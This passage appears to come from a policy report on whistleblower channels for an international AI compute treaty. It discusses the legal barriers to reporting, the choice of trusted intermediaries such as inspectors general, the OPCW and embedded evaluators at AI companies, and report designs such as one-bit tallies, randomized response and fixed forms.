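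The companies seem not to have pressed the objection very hard. Bullock and Arnold found little vocal opposition to the federal bill in mid-2025, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of much AI regulation, had reacted favourably to SB 53. The replies to the objection are convincing when the recipient is a domestic office that can keep a secret. They are less convincing for a treaty, where the recipient may be a rival government or an organisation that employs its citizens.

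### Classified information

If the engineer works on a government project, or the government has classified the site, secrecy law also applies, and immunity under trade secret law is no defence against it.

US law provides routes for reporting classified wrongdoing. Federal employees can report it to an inspector general, a watchdog within the government. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff and contractors bring an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress through an inspector general. These routes work for reports that an agency is breaking US law, but everyone who receives the reports is part of the US government. If that government is hiding a cluster from its treaty partners, Congress might stop it, but nobody who receives the report has a duty to tell the Verifier.

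Telling the Verifier directly could be a serious crime. The Espionage Act punishes anyone who wilfully gives defence information to a person not entitled to receive it, if they have reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years, but anyone who passes such information to a foreign government, intending or believing that it could have either effect, can face life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. The act has no exception for people who reveal real violations. A separate statute forbids federal employees to give classified information to a foreign government's representatives unless the president or the head of their agency has specifically authorized it.

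Export law can apply even to information that isn't classified. Scher and colleagues describe the US rule on "deemed exports", which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as exporting it and requires a licence. An engineer in California who explained a controlled training method to a foreign inspector could break this rule without sending anything abroad. The Economic Espionage Act also makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government.

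The engineer's legal risk therefore depends on what the report contains. Export law does not treat opening facts such as an address as technology, so a report limited to them mostly avoids risk under that law. The Espionage Act can still apply if the government treats the location as defence information. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, but an employee who suspects they have done so must challenge the decision through official procedures rather than ignore it.

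Chinese law is at least as strict. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully provides state secrets or intelligence to organisations or individuals outside the country, which would include the staff of an international inspectorate.

An AI treaty could create new secrets. In US nuclear law, information about the design of weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, which would also stop people from sharing prohibited research. An engineer who described a banned training method to prove that a company was using it might then break the treaty's rules, unless implementing laws made an exception for reports.

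### What implementing laws would have to change

For the engineer to report lawfully to a Verifier, a treaty and the laws that implement it would have to make at least these changes:

- **Violations.** Either the treaty's limits become domestic law, or whistleblower statutes list a suspected breach of the treaty as something people may report.
- **Recipients.** The office that receives reports for the treaty joins the list of permitted recipients in trade secret and whistleblower law.
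- **Secrecy and export.** The government gives a standing authorization for anyone to tell that office the opening facts, even if they are classified.
- **People.** Contractors, suppliers and building workers get the same protection as employees, and no contract can take it away.

The standing authorization would be the hardest to obtain, although under a treaty like the MIRI draft it would mostly cover information the government had already promised to disclose. US law offers a partial model because it requires the government's secrecy agreements to tell employees that they keep their existing rights to report to Congress or an inspector general. Legislators could add the treaty's office to that notice. For military sites, a government might insist that reports go first to a domestic office with the right clearances, but it would then control the channel for reporting its own violations.

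### Two treaty designs

Scher and colleagues put whistleblower protections in Article X of the MIRI draft. They want to fill a gap in nuclear arms control, where neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection system protects informants from their own governments. Baker and colleagues offer no treaty text, but they propose that the Prover and the Verifier agree in advance on the bounds of protected reporting, which could be written into a treaty.

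| | Article X of the MIRI draft | Agreed bounds in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and others with relevant information | Employees of the Prover and of firms in its supply chain |
| What they may report | Credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations, with no limit on technical detail | A high-level description and leads to investigate, but no transfer of models, data or code outside a protected system |
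| Who receives it | The treaty's technical body or the government of any party | The Verifier |
| Nondisclosure agreements | Void where they limit protected reports | Not addressed |
| Help for the whistleblower | A ban on retaliation, which also covers family and close associates; asylum and travel documents | Anonymity, and possibly financial rewards and asylum |

Article X is much stronger on protecting whistleblowers. A state that mistreats one violates the treaty, and the treaty's Executive Council can then call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware. Each state must also set up a national reporting channel that works with the treaty body's channel, so a report that an engineer files at home could presumably reach the international level.

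The draft is weak on protecting secrets. Because a report may go to any party, an American engineer could send a training recipe straight to the Chinese government and claim protection. Sending the recipe to the technical body instead would make little difference. The draft requires that body to guard commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. This clause is meant to let both powers check compliance for themselves, but it would also pass each one's secrets to the other. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's rule that a whistleblower's identity be revealed only when strictly necessary.

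Article X also leaves some doubt about whether people who make protected reports can be prosecuted under secrecy law. It counts criminal actions and imprisonment as forms of retaliation, but it expressly voids only contracts. A prosecutor could argue that charging the engineer under the Espionage Act was ordinary law enforcement rather than retaliation. The clause would be safer if it expressly barred parties from prosecuting anyone under secrecy, espionage or export law for making a protected report.

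Baker and colleagues' bounds deal with the leaks that Article X allows. A Prover can accept a channel more easily if it knows beforehand the most that an employee may lawfully disclose through it. Their proposal leaves open what happens to someone who discloses more than that, for instance by mentioning a detail of the training method while explaining why a declaration is false. If an engineer could lose all protection over a single slip, cautious people would say nothing. The EU's test would avoid this by protecting an engineer who reasonably believed that the detail was necessary.

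The two designs are fairly compatible. Negotiators could keep Article X's protections, use the agreed bounds to define a protected report, and drop the requirement to share every report unfiltered. Rewards would need more care. Scher and colleagues leave them out of their draft and warn that paying whistleblowers may look like paying citizens to defect. Baker and colleagues worry that rewards could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when the Verifier can confirm a report independently.

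A government that is secretly breaking the treaty may ignore its whistleblower law too, so the offer of asylum may matter more than any other clause. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents a 1949 US law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The United States wanted those people partly for what they knew. An AI engineer who fled to a rival state would likewise bring every training method they could remember, however little their report disclosed. A treaty could reduce this risk by arranging asylum in a third country with no frontier AI developers.

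## Choosing an intermediary that both sides can trust

An engineer who wants to report the covert run on 20,000 chips may not know which details would help a rival. An intermediary cleared to see protected information can hear the whole account and remove them. The Prover has to trust the intermediary to keep its technical secrets, and the Verifier has to trust it to forward bad news about the Prover. Few existing institutions would satisfy both.

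### What the intermediary does

1. The intermediary receives the full account under legal protection. The engineer can describe everything, including how the model works, without having to guess what is safe to mention.
2. It checks that the account concerns the agreement by comparing it with the treaty's limits and the Prover's Declaration. A complaint about a bullying manager goes elsewhere. Finding out whether the engineer is right comes later.
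3. It removes secrets. The configuration files, the project's name and the 40% utilisation come out, and 20,000 chips become "10,000 to 30,000". Staff also compare the remaining facts with earlier reports, in case a rival could combine them.
4. It passes on a short finding. For example: a person with direct knowledge reports that 10,000 to 30,000 AI chips at a named site, absent from the Declaration, have been training a model since about March.
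5. It keeps the rest sealed, along with the engineer's name. If the Prover disputes the finding, the intermediary can go back to the record without exposing the engineer.

The second step requires access to the declarations, and the third requires people who understand AI training. A lawyer might not notice that details which are harmless separately reveal the utilisation when combined.

An office that collects several companies' secrets also becomes a target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, works with confidential information from several developers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried in May to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses. A treaty intermediary would do well to refuse copies of model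 weights, since it can report a site and a number of chips without them.

Short findings require the recipient to trust the intermediary's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this in the case of company safety audits, arguing that the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is too young for anyone to build safety standards on opaque judgments about it. Her objection is weaker when the finding is that a cluster was undeclared, because an inspector can visit the building and count the chips. It is stronger when the finding is that a declared cluster computed something other than what the Prover stated, since a visitor can't see that.

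### Six candidates

| Candidate | What it may see | Whom it answers to | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-cleared lawyer | What the client may lawfully tell, and secrets the government clears the lawyer to see | The client, but the government controls the clearance | The government withdraws the clearance |
| National inspector general | Nearly everything in the agencies it oversees | The executive and the legislature | Superiors delay or bury the report |
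| Domestic AI regulator | Companies' trade secrets, but seldom military projects | The home government | It protects a national champion, or the violator is its own government |
| International secretariat | Whatever the treaty lets it collect from every member | A board of member states | Staff leak secrets or spy for their home countries |
| Assessors from neutral states | What both sides agree to show them | The treaty body, if their governments really leave them alone | One side doubts their neutrality, or a rival recruits them |
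| Evaluators embedded in a company | What the company shows them | Their own organisation, under an agreement with the company | The company narrows their access, redacts the finding or ends the agreement |

A lawyer is the easiest intermediary to arrange because US trade secret law already protects confidential disclosures to one. But the government can revoke a lawyer's security clearance. President Trump revoked Mark Zaid's in March 2025, after Zaid had represented a well-known intelligence whistleblower, and a federal judge didn't block the revocation until December. A lawyer also works for the engineer, so neither state would accept the lawyer's summary as impartial. Lawyers are probably more useful for helping the engineer prepare the report than for vouching for it.

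Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue for a domestic regulator. They propose a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, so that companies would worry less about competitors learning their secrets and whistleblowers could expect someone to use the information. They warn that without such an office, there may be no clear chain of command for handling a report, and officials may ignore it. A domestic regulator is probably the best choice for a domestic law or a voluntary accord. Under a treaty, however, the regulator belongs to the Prover, so the Verifier can't be sure that it would report its own government.

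### A national office under pressure: the 2019 Ukraine complaint

The US procedure for intelligence whistleblowers shows how such an office handles a report that embarrasses the people above it. After an employee reports an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who must forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress within seven days, along with any comments. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee may go to the committees directly, after notifying the director and getting instructions on how to protect the secrets in it. The statute does not allow any appeal to a court.

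This process is supposed to take 21 days, but it took 44 for a complaint that an intelligence officer filed on 12 August 2019. The complaint alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The officer kept the main letter unclassified and put classified details in an appendix. A report of a treaty violation might similarly separate the site and date from technical details.

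Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department and let the deadline of 2 September pass. On 3 September, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On 9 September, Atkinson wrote to the committees that a complaint existed, without disclosing what it was about. The House committee's chairman issued a subpoena, the affair became public, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

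If the example run had started on the day an engineer reported it, a 44-day delay would have let the Prover perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times the limit in the MIRI draft. The procedure failed when a credible complaint had to pass through an official who answered to the subject of the complaint. A treaty could remove that step by having the inspector general send the short finding to the Verifier and the home government on the same day.

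Atkinson's letter of 9 September is worth copying too. It revealed no secrets, but it started a political fight that led to the complaint's release. A treaty could require every national office to tell the Verifier when it receives a report, even if it can't yet pass on the contents.

The dispute over what counted as urgent is harder to prevent by design. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is urgent, but the term still covers mainly intelligence activities. It probably wouldn't cover a commercial company's covert training run, so an AI treaty would need its own definition.

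### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The arrangements that followed are the closest thing yet to a cleared intermediary inside a frontier developer. However, the evaluators assess whether AI systems are safe and have no role under any treaty.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that commercially sensitive information about compute and training cannot be public, so evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. It has such an arrangement with METR, six of whose staff now work in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in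 them. Under the earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could veto a review or redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions in theirs.

The new terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but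 found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR therefore published a short adverse finding while most of the evidence stayed confidential, which is roughly what a treaty intermediary has to do. However, Anthropic had volunteered to be assessed, and a company hiding a violation would not.

In November, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

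Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

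Transluce, another nonprofit, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and may request redactions, and that Transluce may not publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for responsible disclosure periods, which delay publication.

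At a company with terms like these, an engineer who wanted to tell an embedded evaluator about an undeclared cluster would first have trouble starting the conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's advance approval. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

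The cluster might also fall outside what the evaluator was asked to assess. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Outside researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding even on the questions it came to answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

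Publication would be the last obstacle. A model from a covert run is internal, so Transluce's terms would bar any public result about it. Apollo's terms would bar a report that rested on the engineer's word, unless the company confirmed its own violation. Anthropic's terms look better, but the company treats compute information as private, so it might well be able to redact the number of chips. Under any of these agreements, a reader could expect at most a notice that the company had withheld something important. None of them provides for sending a finding to a foreign Verifier. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* acknowledges that binding nondisclosure agreements may prevent the group from following its own rules on disclosing flaws.

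Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises the more basic objection that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would have to withdraw from the audit. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, that its need for good relations with companies had shaped the process and that it had offered them a "silent exit option".

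A voluntary exercise may need something like a silent exit to attract participants. Under a treaty, an evaluator's sudden departure should itself trigger a notice to the Verifier. The treaty would also have to let any employee speak to the evaluators unannounced, make opening facts impossible to redact, and stop the company from ending the evaluators' access. With those changes, embedded evaluators could be very good intermediaries, because they already understand the technology and work where the violation would happen. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

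### How the chemical weapons inspectorate handles secrets

An international secretariat doesn't depend as much on the Prover's goodwill, but it has to persuade every member that secrets are safe with it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most developed rules for protecting secrets. Its inspectors visit chemical plants whose owners have trade secrets much like those of AI companies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality.

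The OPCW grades confidential material as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to the damage a leak would do. Staff see only what their work requires. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before the organisation clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Inspectors must keep what they remove from a site to a minimum. The secretariat stores data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

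If there are signs of a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can discipline those responsible. In serious cases, the director-general can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes in which a state accuses the OPCW itself. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a chemical company could not recover its losses from it. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake would probably want a compensation fund.

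An AI treaty could adapt the grades fairly directly. Opening facts would be Restricted, supporting details Protected, and code and training recipes Highly Protected, if the secretariat accepted them at all. The five-year term may need to change, because a training method can lose its value within a year or two, while revealing a whistleblower's name stays dangerous for much longer.

Confidentiality rules do not stop outside spies or staff who decide to break them. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in their car for hacking its wireless network. In 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment that conflicted with the OPCW's report on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An investigation concluded that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality, and the director-general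 denied that they were whistleblowers. Whatever the merits of their complaint, an intermediary's own staff may come to believe that their superiors have buried a finding, and they need a way to report this without going to the press.

### UNSCOM and the fear of spying

States asked to trust an international body will remember UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them. It also depended on national intelligence agencies for leads, satellite pictures and equipment, because Iraq was hiding weapons and the UN had no spies of its own.

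From 1996 UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi radio traffic, with American, British and Israeli help, to learn how security units moved banned material out of the inspectors' way. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were also useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had also, without telling the commission, hidden antennas in the relay system for UNSCOM's surveillance cameras and eavesdropped on the Iraqi military. The United States and Britain had already bombed Iraq in December 1998, and many of their targets belonged to the security apparatus that inspectors had been studying. UNSCOM did not return to Iraq after the bombing.

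The UN replaced it a year later with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. Both rules would suit an AI treaty. Information in a reporting channel naturally flows one way, from the insider to the intermediary, and the intermediary's staff should depend on it alone for their salaries and careers. The MIRI draft's unfiltered sharing would undo this, because the treaty itself would give the United States and China the kind of access that American intelligence had to hide antennas to get in Iraq.

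UNSCOM found and destroyed large quantities of weapons, and probably could not have done so without national intelligence. A secretariat that refuses all such intelligence may do no harm but also miss violations. Insiders' reports could partly replace that intelligence, since they give the secretariat its own source of information.

Assessors could instead come from neutral states, but neutrality has a mixed record. Under the 1953 Korean armistice, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia checked that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. Each side had picked two of the four countries, the commission split along those lines, and its inspections ended in 1956. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, partly because Switzerland was neutral. Journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the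 company in 1970. Neutral assessors are especially hard to find for AI because many of the people who could recognise a valuable training method have worked for American or Chinese developers. A neutral panel would need strict rules on members' past employers and a ban on joining a developer for some years after serving.

### Joint panels and parallel copies

A national intermediary may suppress the report, and a foreign one may exploit it. One answer is a joint commission with members from both sides. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arms, American and Soviet (later Russian) diplomats, officers and technical experts sat on a commission that handled compliance questions. According to Wasil and colleagues, it met several times a year, held special sessions when either side asked, kept its proceedings confidential and decided by consensus. It settled the disputes that arose under the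 treaty. Its successor under New START has not met since October 2021, because Russia stopped attending.

Consensus works well for disputes over what a treaty means but badly for accusations, because the accused state can block them or refuse to attend. A joint panel for AI reports would need the opposite rule, under which a finding goes forward unless both states' halves of the panel vote to stop it, and an absent half counts as agreeing to let it proceed. The panel would also have to work from the short finding alone. If it read the engineer's full account, the rival's experts would learn the training method before anyone had decided whether the report was worth pursuing.

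The other answer is to send parallel copies to two intermediaries, so that neither can bury the report alone. Some invented numbers show the tradeoff. Suppose a national office buries 30% of valid reports and an international one 10%, and each has a 5% chance of leaking what it holds. If they fail independently, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance that the report disappears | Chance that its secrets leak |
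|---|---|---|
| National office alone | 30% | 5% |
| International office alone | 10% | 5% |
| Full copies to both, either may forward | 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% | 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% |
| Full copies to both, both must agree | 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 37% | 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% |
| Full copy to the national office, opening facts to the other | 3% | 5% |

Of the five arrangements, the panel that must agree loses the most reports and leaks technical secrets most often. The last arrangement loses as few reports as two full copies do, and it leaks secrets no more often than a single office because the international office never holds any. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a government that pressures its own inspector general may also pressure the secretariat. The 3% figure also assumes that the international office can act on the opening facts alone. It can do so when the report is about a hidden building,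 but it may need the national office's help when the report is about a false statement of what a known cluster computed.

Some governments will refuse to send even an address abroad before their own officials have seen it. For them, the second copy could stay sealed in an information escrow and be opened if the national office has not forwarded a finding within a fixed period, perhaps the 14 days that American inspectors general get. The office could still correct a mistaken report or arrange to protect a military site, but it could not suppress the report by doing nothing. The copy should also be opened if the office rejects the report as outside the agreement, as the Justice Department's lawyers did in 2019.

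## Designing a report that discloses as little as possible

An intermediary can't leak what an insider never gave it. A shorter report therefore worries the Prover less, but it is also easier to fake and harder to investigate. Reports come in roughly five sizes:

| Report | What it reveals | What it shows | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per person | How many people in a group say something is wrong | That somebody believes there is a violation | One liar raises an alarm, or the Prover frightens the whole group into silence |
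| Match or mismatch with a Declaration | Which statement an employee disputes | That the Prover's account conflicts with what an employee says | The Verifier extracts a secret through a long series of yes-or-no questions |
| Fixed form | The opening facts, such as site and dates | A specific claim that an inspector can check | A rival's agent names a military base to get inspectors inside |
| Sealed file with a hash | Almost nothing until somebody opens the file | That the file has not changed since the insider sealed it | A forger seals a fake, or the Prover traces a marked copy |
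| Full account | Everything the insider knows | The most, because investigators can cross-check the details | A rival obtains the technology |

### One bit per person

Harack and colleagues describe a theoretical ideal in which each employee gives a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The scheme requires a designated group of staff who are certain to know whether the Prover is complying. Each regularly visits a secure building in a neutral place to answer the question in private. A computer collects the answers, perhaps over many days, and gives the Verifier and the Prover only the total. Even a tightly structured interview could reveal much more.

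How much a total of one or two means depends on how often people report real violations and how often they make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 people know about a covert training run and each reports it with probability 5%. All 30 stay silent with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so at least one reports with probability 79%. Now suppose that a different company, with 500 staff, is complying with the agreement, but each employee has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. At least one false report then arises with probability 39%. Requiring more reports before raising an alarm changes both figures:

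| Reports needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the covert run | Chance of a false alarm at the complying company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 39% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 1.4% |

A threshold of two removes more than three quarters of the false alarms but misses more than half of the real violations. If staff visit four times a year and their mistakes on each visit are independent, the complying company has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm a year with a threshold of one, and a 31% chance with a threshold of two.

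These calculations assume that people decide independently, which colleagues seldom do. One threat from a manager could silence all 30 witnesses. A team that misunderstands the rules could also file ten false reports about a permitted run, and only a threshold of eleven or more would filter them out.

The Verifier also can't tell from a single bit where to investigate. It could learn more by asking for a separate total for each site, but small groups make it easier to identify the person who answered yes. Suppose the Prover sends 30 people in one round and 29 of the same people in the next, and the total falls from one to zero. The person who stayed behind is then the main suspect. The Verifier should therefore choose who attends, and the computer should probably announce only whether the total reached the threshold.

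Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about the scheme for a different reason. The Prover can hide the work from everyone in the designated group, fill the group with loyal staff, or privately threaten their families. Threats can work even if the Prover can't identify a whistleblower, as long as staff believe that it can or that it will punish all of them. Controls on the Prover's computer systems might show who saw what information and when, which would make it harder to keep the group ignorant. For the rest of their report, they assume that whistleblower programmes can help in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects. A commercial AI developer falls somewhere in between.

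### Giving each person deniability

An employee who doesn't trust the computer to keep answers anonymous may want an answer that proves nothing about them. Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way to provide this in 1965, for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to group A with a known probability *p* and to group B otherwise. The respondent says only whether it points to the group he or she belongs to. If *p* is 75%, this amounts to giving a true answer three quarters of the time and a false one the rest of the time. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true, but a researcher who knows *p* can estimate how many people belong to group A:

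estimated share in group A = (share answering yes − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

Suppose a company has 200 staff, 10 of whom know of a violation, and the spinner flips a quarter of the answers. If nobody knew of a violation, the expected number of yes answers would be 50. With 10 who know, it is 10 × 0.75 + 190 × 0.25 = 55. The formula correctly turns 55 out of 200 into 5% of staff, or 10 people. But the random flips give the total a standard deviation of about 6, so they could easily produce a difference of 5 by themselves. If the Verifier raised an alarm at 62 or more, it would accuse a complying company about 3% of the time and catch this violation only about one time in seven.

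About 25 of the 200 staff would have to know before the expected total moved by two standard deviations. Warner was mostly interested in large groups. In his example, half the population belongs to group A, and a spinner set at 75% requires about four times as many respondents as direct questions to reach the same precision. The same formula gives a factor of about 17 when only 5% belong, as here. The method gives individuals deniability by hiding them among many others, and a covert project will usually involve too few people to show up in the total.

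Randomised response may not even persuade frightened people to answer honestly. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) argues that where people fear retaliation, it is strategically equivalent to asking them directly, roughly because someone who is afraid of saying yes can ignore the spinner and say no. "Hard garbling", in which a computer changes a fixed share of the no answers to yes, worked better both in theory and in laboratory experiments. The employer learns less from a recorded yes because the employee may have answered no.

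*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, tested hard garbling in a survey of workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (2,245 workers, according to VoxDev). Hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, from a rate of 1.5% under direct questions, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%. Removing the identity of the worker's team from the answers did not increase reporting. That is encouraging for an AI channel, because the Verifier needs to know which site or team an answer concerns. However, unlike a worker who was hit by a supervisor, an engineer may not know whether a training run breaks the rules.

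Hard garbling would suit the 200-person company better than a spinner if the computer changed few answers. If it changed 5% of the no answers to yes, the expected number of recorded yes answers would be 10 if nobody knew of a violation and 19.5 if 10 people knew and answered honestly, a difference of about three standard deviations. But in the second case about half of the recorded yes answers would be real, so the people who gave them would have little protection from a government willing to punish everyone recorded as answering yes. If the computer changed 25%, only about one in six would be real, but the difference would shrink to little more than one standard deviation. If only one or two of the ten dared to answer yes, the total would not reveal the violation at either rate.

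### Checking the employer's statements

A report can be almost as small as one bit and still show the Verifier where to look, if the employee compares what they know with something the Prover has already stated. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a supervised computer, where an employee reads the employer's declarations while neither side can see the screen. The computer can hold information such as training code and the division of computing power between projects, but not model weights, which usually need a whole cluster. Employees see only what relates to their own work, so they learn little that they didn't already know.

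The Verifier's representative can confirm that the employee reviewed the material, and the Prover's representative can confirm that the Verifier did not. The Prover can't see the screen either, which makes it harder for it to intimidate the employee.

The Prover could still cheat by showing the employee an accurate declaration and giving the Verifier a false one. Baker and colleagues therefore let the Verifier take only a cryptographic hash of the employee's declaration from the computer. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. The Verifier can compare this hash with the hash of the declaration used elsewhere in the verification process to confirm that both are the same document, without reading it.

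The result might be "everything about my work is correct" or "at least one statement is false". If the declaration has 200 numbered statements, letting the employee identify the false one adds less than eight bits of information. The Verifier would then know, for example, that statement 112, about the use of a certain cluster in April, conflicts with what someone who worked there remembers, but not who is right or what the cluster computed.

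Further yes-or-no questions would gradually remove the protection. The Verifier could find the utilisation to the nearest percentage point with seven questions, by asking whether it is above 50%, then, depending on the answer, above 25% or 75%, and so on. Twenty questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The Verifier could also spread the questions over several employees, so a limit has to apply to each project as well as to each person.

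The computer is another weak point because the Prover prepares its contents. Hidden software could record how long each employee spent on each page, and a long pause at statement 112 might reveal who reported a violation. Both sides would need to inspect the machine and then keep it in the room. Employees also can't notice what is missing from parts of the declaration they never see.

### A fixed form

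An electrician who has seen a hidden cluster has no declaration to compare it with. A form with fixed fields lets the electrician report the opening facts without having to decide what is safe to include:

- **Type of violation:** one of the four ways to break an agreement, from a list
- **Site:** a square on a standard map, or the number of a declared facility
- **Dates:** the first and last month, within the past two years
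- **Number of chips:** one of eight ranges
- **How the person knows:** saw it, read about it at work, or heard about it from someone else

If the map has a million squares, the first four fields allow about 18 billion different reports, which is 34 bits of information. A model with 690 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 11 trillion bits, which is too many for anyone to smuggle out through this form.

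Counting bits is a limited measure of secrecy, because a valuable training method can fit into two sentences. The form should therefore have no comment box and accept no attachments. Colleagues may also recognise the insider's vocabulary and punctuation in free text. In the last field, "saw it" identifies the insider if only one person could have seen the cluster, so the intermediary might withhold that answer and pass on only a general assessment of reliability.

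An inspector can learn from a completed form where to go and what to look for. The form proves little, since anyone can file a false one with little effort. A malicious report could be more damaging than a false bit, because it names a place. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee to report that a missile base contains undeclared chips, hoping to force an inspection there. A Prover will reasonably want protection against this before it accepts a channel that any employee can use.

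### Waiting for a second report

Some people would support an accusation but don't want to be the first to make it. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that these people deposit their accusations with an agent, who releases each one only when a set number of others have made a matching accusation. Their main example is sexual harassment at universities, though they also discuss whistleblowing. A person depositing a report doesn't know whether it is the first, but if it is released, they won't be the only accuser. The reports also corroborate each other better than public accusations do because, unless the accusers colluded, later ones can't have copied earlier reports they never saw.

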